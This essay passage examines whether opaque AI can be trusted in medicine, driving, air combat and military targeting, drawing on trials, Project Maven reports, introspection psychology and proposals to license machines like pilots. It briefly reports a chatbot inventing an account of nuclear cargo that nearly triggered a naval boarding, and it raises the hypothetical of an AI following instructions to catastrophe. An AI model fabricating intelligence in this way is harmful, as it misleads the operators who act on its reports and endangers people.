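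The labour saving is easier to interpret. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do and cleared healthy women just as accurately. Where radiologists are scarce, the saving would be a benefit even if the AI found no extra cancers.

Radiologists also found more cancers with AI in a German study of 463,094 women in routine screening, which *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, but the study was not randomised. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI with two other prospective studies and reports a detection rate 13% higher with AI, with a confidence interval from 17% lower to 55% higher. The paper advises against using that figure because the studies addressed different questions.

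A similar tool brought patients no measurable benefit in a British trial. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied 93,326 chest X-rays at five National Health Service trusts. On randomly chosen days, software moved X-rays that looked abnormal to the front of the queue. The median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. But patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan with or without prioritization, and those with lung cancer were diagnosed after 44 days instead of 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

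The researchers suspect that the hospitals lacked the staff and appointments to act on faster reports. In an earlier study by members of the same team, a radiographer read each X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a scan that day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. A hospital that bought the software without changing anything else would have sped up one step without shortening the overall process.

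Sánchez also found evidence of harm, though from weaker studies. A model that hospitals already used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scored 0.63 in an outside test. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would assign the higher risk score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in another study, after doctors had got used to such help, the share in whom they found adenomas without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That study only compared two periods, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, it weakens the safeguard in the mine-clearing example, where people who could still do the job took over from a failing machine.

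### Dogfights in simulators and in the air

Fighter combat is a narrow task with a clear winner, but simulated fights may not test an AI pilot thoroughly. In August 2020 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered AI pilots for a simulated F-16. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset, in all five rounds. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position, which real sensors would not provide. It also fired head-on at close range, which safety rules forbid pilots to practise.

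Five wins in a row are limited evidence of the program's skill. A program that won only 55% of its fights would win five in a row about one time in twenty, and all five wins were against the same man.

DARPA later moved its AI pilots into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. In 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights, but DARPA did not say who won. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI agent fly a Gripen E fighter in long-range practice engagements, the last of them against another real aircraft. The companies announced success without publishing an error rate.

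These flights show that AI can handle a fast aircraft within agreed rules. They give almost no evidence of whether it would attack the right aircraft in a war, because everyone involved knew in advance who the opponent was, no airliner strayed into the area, and the opponent had no chance to spend months studying the software for weaknesses.

Mary Cummings, a professor of engineering and former US Navy fighter pilot, draws a similar lesson from driverless cars. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Cummings (2026) argues that only real-world testing uncovers "latent failure modes", faults that stay hidden until the right conditions occur. She warns that developers who test AI weapons only in simulation could miss something catastrophic. She expects such weapons to handle uncertainty poorly, as the cars do, and considers generative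 AI, the kind behind chatbots, highly unsuitable for them. But she prefers rigorous testing to a ban, and calls for physical test ranges and common evaluation methods.

Waymo's freeway problems, which came after her paper, support her point about hidden faults but also suggest a limit to her remedy. The faults in Waymo's cars emerged over a vast number of ordinary journeys, and most of those faults hurt nobody. A test range can reproduce smoke and jamming, but it cannot provide nearly as many encounters, or an enemy whose life depends on fooling the machine.

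### How accurate is AI targeting?

Most public information about the accuracy of AI targeting concerns Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find people and objects in drone video. It has since become the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines many kinds of intelligence and suggests targets. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an early report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy within a week of reaching the field. But in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

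Both figures could be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also flags 100 rocks and sheds as vehicles. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its 180 detections are wrong. An analyst looking for every possible vehicle might accept that error rate, but it would be terrible for software that chose what to bomb. An accuracy figure for targeting means little unless the army also says whether it measured the share of targets found or the share of detections that were correct.

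In the best-known public comparison with people, analysts from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly about 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. Maven's training images came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. The podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses how poorly the software suited Ukraine's snow and Russian tanks in early 2022, until engineers retrained it overnight on new satellite images. The 60% figure may therefore be well out of date. Manson also says that attempts to put automatic target recognition on drones had not succeeded, partly because the software was difficult to fit to many kinds of aircraft.

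Attentive analysts may be the wrong comparison for an unreliable algorithm, because the army films far more than its analysts can watch, and without the algorithm nobody would check much of the footage. Kraus writes that during one American raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

Identifying an object is only the first step towards a strike, and no armed force has published figures comparing how often it hits the wrong person or building with AI and without it. The closest public figure comes from Israel's war in Gaza. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that a manual check of several hundred names flagged by Lavender, a system that identifies suspected militants, had found about 90% of them to be correct. The Israeli military disputes the magazine's account of how it used the system. Even if the figure is correct, it can't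 be compared with the error rate of officers doing the same work without the software, because nobody has published that rate.

Officials do publicise speed. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The share of mistakes would have to fall by four-fifths to keep the daily number of mistakes the same. The article also describes an artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" as suggestions appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. Kraus concludes that it is unclear how automating war affects civilian deaths overall.

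*Американските въоръжени сили вече използват изкуствен интелект в мащабни размери*, from Bulgaria's national broadcaster BNT, retells a CNN report of a recent near-miss. An American analyst asked a chatbot about a ship's cargo, and the chatbot produced a false account of nuclear materials bound for Iran. A second analyst used another AI tool to put the account into the standard military format. Commanders called off an operation to board the Chinese-flagged ship minutes before it was due to start.

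Outsiders often cannot tell whether AI contributed to a particular death. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Anna Hehir (2026), who campaigns against autonomous weapons that target people, discusses American strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly killed civilians. She writes that the Department of War, when pressed, said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Critics can also blame AI too quickly, as some did after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Albergotti's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blame human analysts for that strike.

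There is therefore good evidence that opaque systems do better than the alternative at driving on city streets and reading breast X-rays, but hardly any that they do better at choosing whom to attack. Driving and reading X-rays are both narrow tasks, performed in huge numbers, and people can find out fairly reliably whether the machine was right. A crash is obvious at once, and a biopsy usually settles a suspicious X-ray within weeks, although a missed cancer may take two years to appear. These conditions make a benefit easier to detect, but they do not guarantee one, as the lung cancer trial showed.

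Armies make many targeting decisions but get very little feedback on them. After a missile destroys a house, the army that fired it may never learn who was inside. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who insisted that ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had adopted Maven's AI sooner. He may be right, but nobody can test the claim on a single strike. To find out, an army could record every target its software proposed and investigate a random sample of the resulting strikes, including those that drew no complaints.

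## Can people explain their own decisions any better?

An investigator who wants to know why an army bombed a particular house can usually get a reason from the officer who approved the strike, but not from a network that flagged the house. Many people think this justifies a double standard, in which machines have to be more transparent than people who make the same decisions. Philosophers who reject the double standard suspect that the officer's reason may be little more than a plausible story.

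### The argument against a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people set the bar for machines too high because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Intuition and hunches drive many human decisions, and people often invent reasons afterwards without realising it. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in order to attack it:

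1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

Zerilli and colleagues still want people to get explanations of a machine's decisions, but the kind people give one another. A doctor who prescribes flu medicine mentions the patient's sneezing and headache, and nobody expects her to describe what her neurons were doing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of making sense of behaviour the "intentional stance", because it treats whatever is acting as an agent with beliefs and aims.

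In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019), a lawyer in the US Army Reserve, applies the same thinking to war. She discusses Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a malfunction. Petrov gave sensible reasons: it made no sense to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, the warning system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, and Kovite thinks the feeling probably influenced his decision more than the reasons did. Nobody can check whether this was true of Petrov, so her claim depends on psychologists' findings about other people.

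### Stockings, detergent and swapped photographs

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, tested whether people can tell what has influenced them. In one study, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the one they thought was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

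In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the share who gave the expected answer, in this case Tide, from 10% to 20% on average across eight such cues. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said their mothers used Tide, or they liked the box.

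These reasons were not necessarily false. If 10% of students say "Tide" without a cue and 20% say it with one, about half of those who say it with the cue would have said it anyway, and for them "my mother uses Tide" may be true. The shoppers, however, had no good reason to prefer any of the stockings, which were identical. Nisbett and Wilson also said that they had mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They thought people would report an influence accurately when it was easy to notice and a plausible cause of what they did.

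*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further and argues that sceptics misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. For example, a shopper may know that one pair of stockings seemed finer to her without knowing that its position made it seem so.

The strangest cases involve patients whose surgeons had cut the fibres joining the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment in which researchers showed a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene to his right. He then pointed to a matching card with each hand, a chicken with his right and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow scene, yet he explained without hesitation that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. In a similar test described in *A little history goes a long way*,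 a patient stood up because his right hemisphere had read a command to do so, but he said he needed to stretch.

These patients show that someone can give a fluent explanation without access to the real cause. But surgery had cut off the speaking half of their brains from the information it needed, so their cases cannot show how often other people do this.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found something similar in people who had not had the operation. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13% of these trials, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.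 *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that some people praised features that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness and have since found it in moral judgements and consumer choices.

Some of these people may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran computer versions of the experiment with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after a swap whether or not the person mentioned it. But Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out reluctance to speak up.

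A wide pupil does not prove that someone was aware of the swap, so Grassi and colleagues have not fully settled the matter. Even if they are right, their explanation does little to show that people's accounts of themselves are reliable. If participants did notice the swap, they gave reasons for a choice they knew they had never made, and an investigator could not rely on those reasons either.

### When people do know their reasons

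Diagnosing an illness, where a doctor deliberately weighs several known factors, differs considerably from picking the prettier of two strangers. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied choices more like diagnosis. Each participant chose 100 times between two homes to rent, or two films, that differed in nine features, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices.

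A correlation of 1 would mean that the reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with the fitted ones, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 in one with films. Decision scientists who heard about the homes experiments in advance had predicted only 0.44. The researchers also paid other people to work out a participant's weights from that person's choices. These observers' estimates had an average correlation of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so participants seem to have known something about their own decisions that observers could not tell from their choices.

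They described their method less accurately. Only 35% to 47% correctly reported which of three mental shortcuts they had used, though guessing would have given about 17%. Individual accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The experiments could not have revealed an influence like the position of the stockings, because participants could see all nine features and the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they chose.

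Morris and colleagues have therefore not refuted Nisbett and Wilson. People seem to report fairly well on factors they knowingly weigh, and badly on influences they do not notice. Kovite describes a 2011 attack in Afghanistan that probably involved an unnoticed influence. American soldiers called in an air strike on girls cutting grass with sickles, having mistaken them for armed men building a fighting position. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers there every day of the previous week, which may have made the sickles look like weapons. A commander could report weighing the risk to the troops, but could hardly report how fear had changed what they saw.

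The argument against a double standard is therefore most convincing for recognition tasks, such as Hinton's example of reading a handwritten number. It is less convincing for deliberate judgements, such as whether a target is worth the expected civilian deaths, because people can say a good deal about what they weighed. This distinction is partly a guess, since none of these experiments tested trained professionals at their own work.

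### Why other people seem easier to understand

People may tolerate opacity in human decisions because they do not notice it. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner ran three experiments with about 400 online participants each. Participants read about a decision made by either a person or an algorithm and rated how well they understood the process from 1 to 7. Half had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating.

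| Average rating | Person | Algorithm | Person, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a prisoner will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing a job applicant's video | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Reading a medical scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

At first, participants thought they understood the judge much better than the algorithm. After they tried to explain how a judge decides, most of that gap disappeared. Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume a judge does much the same. In a further experiment, participants who first had to list ways they differed from a radiologist no longer overrated their understanding of the radiologist more than their understanding of the algorithm.

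The researchers also report three experiments suggesting that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers, and another in which the illusion of understanding increased trust in human decisions. This is good evidence that some of the public's preference for human decision-makers is poorly founded. But the ratings measure how well people feel they understand. Someone who cannot describe how a radiologist reads a scan doesn't know radiology, but another radiologist might describe it quite well.

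Using oneself as a guide to other people may also be reasonable. A parent who imagines being a judge will get a lot wrong, but will at least know that the judge understands what prison is. Bonezzi and colleagues did not test whether this helps, which would require asking people to predict the decisions of judges and algorithms and counting how often they were right.

### Can a reason bind the person who gives it?

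Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people are often wrong about what caused a decision, but points out that giving a reason changes what they do next. Suppose a recruiter says she turned down an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone equally inexperienced, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency, so she has an incentive to follow her stated reason in later decisions. A separate program that explains an opaque model has no such effect, because it describes the model without changing it.

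Peters draws support from research on choice blindness. When experimenters later offered people the same pair of faces, those who had defended the swapped photograph tended to choose it. In another experiment, researchers misreported people's own political opinions to them. Many accepted the false version, and the change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

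These findings suggest that reasons influence later behavior, but the participants became consistent by sticking to a preference they had never had. Likewise, the recruiter's commitment protects future applicants more than the man she has already rejected, perhaps because of his accent. Peters acknowledges that nobody has tested whether human explanations predict later decisions better than AI explanations do.

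The contrast is less sharp for a chatbot than for a separate explaining program. A reason a language model gives normally stays in its input for the rest of the conversation and can affect its later answers. It does not affect a new conversation unless someone has stored it, whereas the recruiter and her colleagues remember what she said.

Peters also mentions the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's reply that institutions make up for some of the blind spots of individuals. An appeal court, for instance, can overturn a judge whose stated reasons do not support the sentence, whatever the judge's actual motives were. A court could review a machine's results too, but it would have no reasoning to examine unless someone supplied an explanation and could show that it was accurate.

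### Familiar mistakes and new ones

Hill is willing to grant that machines are as transparent as people but disputes the second premise. Two decision-makers can be equally opaque even if the hidden part of one is much more dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly and work in much the same way, so people know roughly what mistakes to expect from each other. AI systems learn from very different data, pursue different goals and change quickly. Hill's extreme example is an AI that follows its instructions in a way no human would, by turning the universe into paper clips.

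Zerilli and colleagues observe that people are biased too, and conclude that bias in machines does not justify holding them to a higher standard of transparency. Hill answers that an AI system may discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for.

This seems to be the best of the replies. It raises the same difficulty as the mine-clearing example, where the army could not estimate the chance of an unfamiliar failure. But Hill exaggerates how safe and uniform people are. Ordinary people have planned massacres, and two copies of the same program are far more alike than any two officers.

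Hill concedes that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and people had observed it for a long time. A mine detector whose software stayed the same for years would come much closer to meeting these conditions than a chatbot that its developer replaces every few months. The argument therefore supports asking for more evidence about unfamiliar machines, and an explanation is only one kind of evidence.

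### Repairs, secrets and refused loans

Engineers sometimes need to look inside a machine in a way that nobody needs to look inside a person. If a driver enters a closed lane because he misread a sign, a police officer can tell him the lane is closed. When Waymo's cars entered construction zones, engineers had to find out what had gone wrong in the software, not just that the cars had taken the road to be open. In a later paper, Zerilli himself discusses when an explanation has to go deeper than beliefs and aims.

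Unlike software, people also have a right to privacy, which would be a reason not to search an officer's mind even if a scanner could do it. But these differences mainly concern what engineers and investigators should be able to examine. They do not show that a passenger needs an explanation of every turn the car makes.

Companies also keep some systems opaque on purpose. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that they defend this as a way to protect trade secrets or to prevent people from gaming the system. Its authors had argued in earlier work, however, that people have limited power to game even a fully transparent system. Bonezzi and colleagues describe the case of Eric Loomis, whose six-year sentence depended partly on an algorithm that rated him likely to reoffend. Loomis appealed because the algorithm was proprietary, which prevented him from understanding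 how it had rated him. The opacity of human minds does not answer that complaint, because a company's files, unlike a judge's brain, can be opened for inspection.

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) objects to opacity without holding machines to a stricter standard than people. It argues that an opaque decision can threaten the autonomy of the people it affects, even if the decider does the job excellently, and whether the decider is a machine or a person. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan without telling her why. Whether a clerk or a program turned her down, she does not know if she should pay off a debt, look for a better job or try another bank. She may also want some assurance that the bank considered her case properly.

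This is a good argument for giving reasons when a decision affects someone's plans and they can do something in response. People as well as machines would have to explain more, since many recruiters never tell applicants why they failed. The argument is much weaker for a mine detector, because a man crossing a field needs to know where the mines are and has little use for knowing why the detector found them.

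### A question before an air strike

In 2015 American forces attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing about 40 civilians. They had mistaken it for a similarly shaped building nearby that the Taliban occupied. Kovite recounts that before the attack, a member of the aircraft's crew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The person directing the crew from the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. Kovite blames the limits of human insight and thinks a machine would be unlikely to use such circular reasoning. She may be right about a well-designed machine, but she offers no test results.

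The crew member was asking whether they had the right building, and the reply assumed that they did. Someone on the radio could have spotted this mistake and held fire without knowing what was happening in the speaker's brain. If an opaque network had flagged the compound, the crew might have had only a label and a confidence score, with no argument to check for mistakes.

An army cannot reasonably refuse every opaque system just because nobody can trace what caused its outputs, since the army often cannot trace what caused its own officers' decisions either. But officers can usually give reasons that others can challenge before anyone fires. An army that replaces an officer's judgement with an opaque system loses that check, so it needs another way to catch mistakes, even if the system makes fewer of them.

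## Are soldiers and pilots trusted for reasons that carry over to machines?

An army can prevent some mistakes before anyone fires by controlling whom it trusts with a weapon. It selects and trains recruits, gives them rules, watches how they behave, and takes away their authority if they fail, all without reading their minds. Airlines treat pilots similarly. If these steps justify trusting a person, equally good steps might justify the same trust in a machine, even if nobody could explain its outputs.

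### How a person gets authority

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes how authorities certify people for dangerous jobs through tests, hours of experience and continuing checks of fitness for duty. A driver's licence is a mild example. Applicants take a written and a practical test, start with a permit, and can lose the licence for driving badly. Pilots and nuclear plant operators also need a minimum education and a minimum number of supervised hours. *ATCion* (2026) quotes American rules that require at least 40 hours of flying for a private pilot and 250 for a commercial pilot.

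This permission can be narrow. Air traffic controllers qualify for one block of airspace, called a sector, and must train separately for each additional one. In Britain they must also spend at least 14 hours a month controlling aircraft to stay qualified. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms and found that qualifying earned a controller only basic trust from colleagues. Controllers working beside someone newly qualified were cautious and spelled out their intentions. They took shortcuts only with people whose style they knew well.

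Rules of engagement limit when and against whom soldiers may use force. Keith Dear, the former intelligence officer who proposed baselining, told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that officers mostly don't rely on trust when they delegate: "we train, parametrise, validate and verify". An officer checks that a subordinate has had the right training, understands the rules, and has used the weapon enough, and compares how the subordinate and others cope with pressure. The officer then sets limits and checks that the subordinate keeps to them "nine times out of 10". If things still go wrong, the army changes the training or removes the person from the job. Dear thought broadly the same process applied to machines, although an autopilot that kept to its limits only nine times out of ten would be unacceptable.

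### Check rides and assault dogs

James Black of RAND Europe told the same hearing that because the human mind is a black box, armies at some point accept the risk of trusting a trained person to respond reasonably. In Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System’s Safety*, Mark Roboff, then chairman of an industry committee on AI in aviation, made a similar argument about pilots. Pilots take a check ride, a test flight with an examiner, but nobody studies their neurons. Roboff suggested that regulators should judge neural networks in a similar way, with training data corresponding to ground school and simulator tests to the check ride.

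Wood, who pointed out that a commander cannot list a soldier's movements in an unknown tunnel any more than a drone's, also draws a comparison with military dogs. An assault dog is opaque because nobody can ask it why it did something, and it occasionally does something nobody wanted. Armies still use these dogs after long training, with a handler who has learned when the individual dog will behave, when it may not, and when it will misbehave predictably. An animal psychologist might understand dogs in general much better than the handler does and still be worse at predicting this one.

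Wood gives the example of his dog, Buddy, who has at least six ways of sniffing. One means Buddy has found food, and Wood has to get him on the leash quickly. Wood could describe that sniff to a stranger as faster and more frantic, but the stranger would not know what it was faster than. For the same reason, Wood thinks an AI system's explanations will help soldiers less than long experience with that particular system. He would call the person in charge of the system a handler instead of a user.

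Wood acknowledges that machines and animals differ in many ways. His comparison sets a higher standard than armies may want to meet. After two years, a handler still has the same dog, but a supplier may replace a model that an officer has used for two months. The Department of War's 30-day target for new models would leave almost no time to get to know any of them. Wood also leaves aside systems that keep learning in use. A dog's posture often shows what it is about to do, but a network gives no such warning unless its designers build one in. On 25 May 2023, Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on teams of people and machines, recommended to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that designers make machines report when they are uncertain or encounter something absent from their training data.

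Pilots already defer to machines in some tasks. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 fighters taking off from American aircraft carriers. In its flight manual, the Navy instructs pilots to stay "out of the loop" during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. The pilot watches and remains responsible. This is a good argument against insisting on human control everywhere, but a weak one for opaque systems, because a catapult launch is nearly the same every time and engineers understand the physics.

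### Sending software to controller school

Some researchers want to license machines much as authorities license people. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposed this to the US Air Force. A licence would cover particular missions in particular conditions, and the authority would widen it as evidence came in. For example, a reconnaissance drone might first get permission to fly in light winds over flat ground. It would next qualify for strong winds and for areas with tall obstacles, but not both together, and only later for general use. A system that kept learning would need a new licence from time to time. Researchers at the University of Stuttgart are building an "AI flight school" in a simulator, with an automatic instructor and an automatic examiner. ILS Stuttgart's *Trusting AI Pilots?* leaves open whether passing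 would be enough to earn a licence or satisfy the public.

The most realistic trial so far took place in air traffic control. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) put two programs through a version of the basic course at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company. Human trainees spend five months on this course and work through about 30 simulator exercises before an unseen exam. The programs could practise on the same exercises, and each then took three half-hour exams controlling simulated traffic. Instructors watched and wrote reports, and a qualified assessor decided the result.

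| | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Controlling | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Planning | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Coordination with other sectors | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Both programs failed on safety even though the assessors' comments record that they kept the aircraft far enough apart. Trainees have to give instructions that would keep two aircraft apart even if the controller said nothing more, for instance because a pilot was slow to respond. The assessors counted six occasions on which Hawk failed to do this. Both programs would have passed a test that only counted near misses. The instructors noticed the weakness from the instructions the programs gave, without reading any code. An exam can therefore show something about how a machine works as well as whether it succeeds. This partly answers William Boothby's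 worry that a system may pass its tests by reaching right answers for wrong reasons.

However, Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers, and Falcon searches mathematically for efficient routes. Neither is a neural network. Carvell and colleagues have shown that instructors can mark a machine about as consistently as they mark a trainee, but not yet that an opaque machine can pass. They also left out two of the six areas in which instructors mark human trainees. One was talking to pilots, which the simulator handled, and the other was "human factors", which includes a trainee's attitude and how well they recover from their own mistakes.

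It is also unclear which people a machine should have to match, since human pilots vary widely in ability, as Vertical's *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* notes. A pass mark that suits a person may also be too low for a machine that makes many more decisions. Stadelmann's *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* gives the example of inspection software that judges 95% of images correctly but may have to judge 30 in a row to inspect a large object. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 78.5%.

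### Strange errors and shared intentions

Three half-hour exams cover a tiny sample of a controller's career. They are enough for a human trainee partly because the college has watched that person for months, and partly because examiners already know so much about people. Someone who can keep a dozen aircraft apart also knows that there are passengers in them, and will not lose the skill because the aircraft are an unusual colour on the screen. Examiners do not need to test such things in a person, but they can assume much less about a neural network.

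Stadelmann illustrates this with a riddle in which a surgeon, "who is the boy's father", says he cannot operate on his own son. Asked how the surgeon was related to the boy, a language model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, which is the right answer to a similar riddle that is common on the internet. A newer model may well answer correctly, but few examiners would have thought to ask a human candidate this question.

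People can get used to strange errors if the system stays the same long enough. The controllers whom Procter and Rouncefield observed use software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. They learn from experience and from each other in which unusual cases to doubt its predictions and check them against their other tools. They are also trained never to base a decision on such tools alone. So unfamiliarity is a good reason to begin with narrow tasks and close supervision, as the licensing proposals do, but it is not a permanent objection.

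Shared intentions are harder to replace. Kenneth Payne told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that British forces practise mission command, in which a commander states the aim and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. This works because subordinates think somewhat like the commander, and the armed forces put great effort into teaching them to. Payne said it works less well with machines.

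Van Diggelen's answer to this was what he called prior control. Before a mission, the commander thinks through what might happen and tells the machine what to do in each case, much as human teams do. This should work for a drone that will meet fairly few situations, but it fails in situations nobody thought of, which is where mission command is most useful. An officer who came across the enemy crews in Earl Attlee's campfire example might realise, without any instructions, that the commander would not want them killed.

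Large language models have made the contrast less sharp, because they can often work out what an instruction is meant to achieve. Payne said that GPT-4's results on psychological tests of understanding other minds had given him pause. But a model that can describe a commander's aim may still fail to act on it under pressure. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, asked the witnesses on 25 May whether anyone could train a machine to respond instinctively in the right way, as an army trains a soldier, which he doubted. Van Diggelen's rule was that an army should not use AI whose behaviour is very unpredictable to the people working with it.

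### Punishment and refusal

A machine cannot be sent to prison for shooting a prisoner, as a soldier can, but this matters less to its behaviour than it first appears. Armies threaten punishment because they cannot adjust a soldier's motives directly, whereas developers can at least try to change how a machine behaves. Threats also do little to prevent honest mistakes, such as taking a sickle for a rifle. Fear can also cause harm. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, summarises the roboticist Ron Arkin's argument that frightened soldiers tend to shoot first and ask questions later. A machine has no instinct to save itself, so its designers can make it wait for more information even if the delay gets it destroyed.

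But the threat of punishment also makes people careful before anything goes wrong, and with a machine, those who build and deploy it need that incentive. Lohn gives the example of carmakers, which have to pay damages and recall defective vehicles. If an army replaced soldiers with machines and gave nobody else a comparable reason to take care, it would lose a real safeguard.

Refusal is a more serious difference, because soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. A designer can program a weapon not to fire at a marked hospital, and it will not fire because a sergeant is shouting, whereas many people give in to such pressure. But whoever controls the software can remove the rule. Black told the Lords that outsiders find it very hard to tell what rules of engagement a machine is operating under, and that an enemy could change them by flicking a switch.

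In any government, a leader who wants soldiers to massacre civilians needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse or tell a journalist. With autonomous weapons, the leader may need only a few technicians. Arkin suggests that machines fighting beside soldiers could report the crimes they record. This might deter a platoon, but it would do little to prevent a crime ordered by the people who own the recordings. Testing can't solve the problem of a leader needing fewer people to cooperate, because a weapon that works perfectly could still carry out the massacre. A state could reduce the danger by requiring several people to approve any change to a weapon's limits, but it would then rely on those people to refuse.

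### Can anyone learn from a machine's mistakes?

In his June 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Boothby accepts that people make mistakes and probably make more as war gets faster. He suggests the important difference is that others can identify, understand, forgive and learn from a person's error, but may not discover in time, or ever, why an AI system went wrong.

He may overestimate how well people can explain their own errors. The experiments on stockings and swapped photographs suggest that a pilot could sincerely give the wrong reason for an error. Organisations still learn from such errors by comparing the person's account with recordings and similar cases, and they could do the same with a machine. Engineers may also be able to rerun the software on the same inputs and change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with a pilot.

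Once developers find the input that caused an error, they still have to correct the system. In January 2025 the assessors told Hawk's developers that the program planned only for the short term and seemed to miss the bigger picture. The developers changed its logic so that it detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft in advance, and in August it passed the planning exam. They could make this precise repair because they knew which rules produced the behaviour. If Hawk had been a neural network, they would probably have had to retrain it with more examples, without being sure that it would learn the intended behaviour. Waymo's cars entered another construction closure a few months after the software update that was meant to keep them out.

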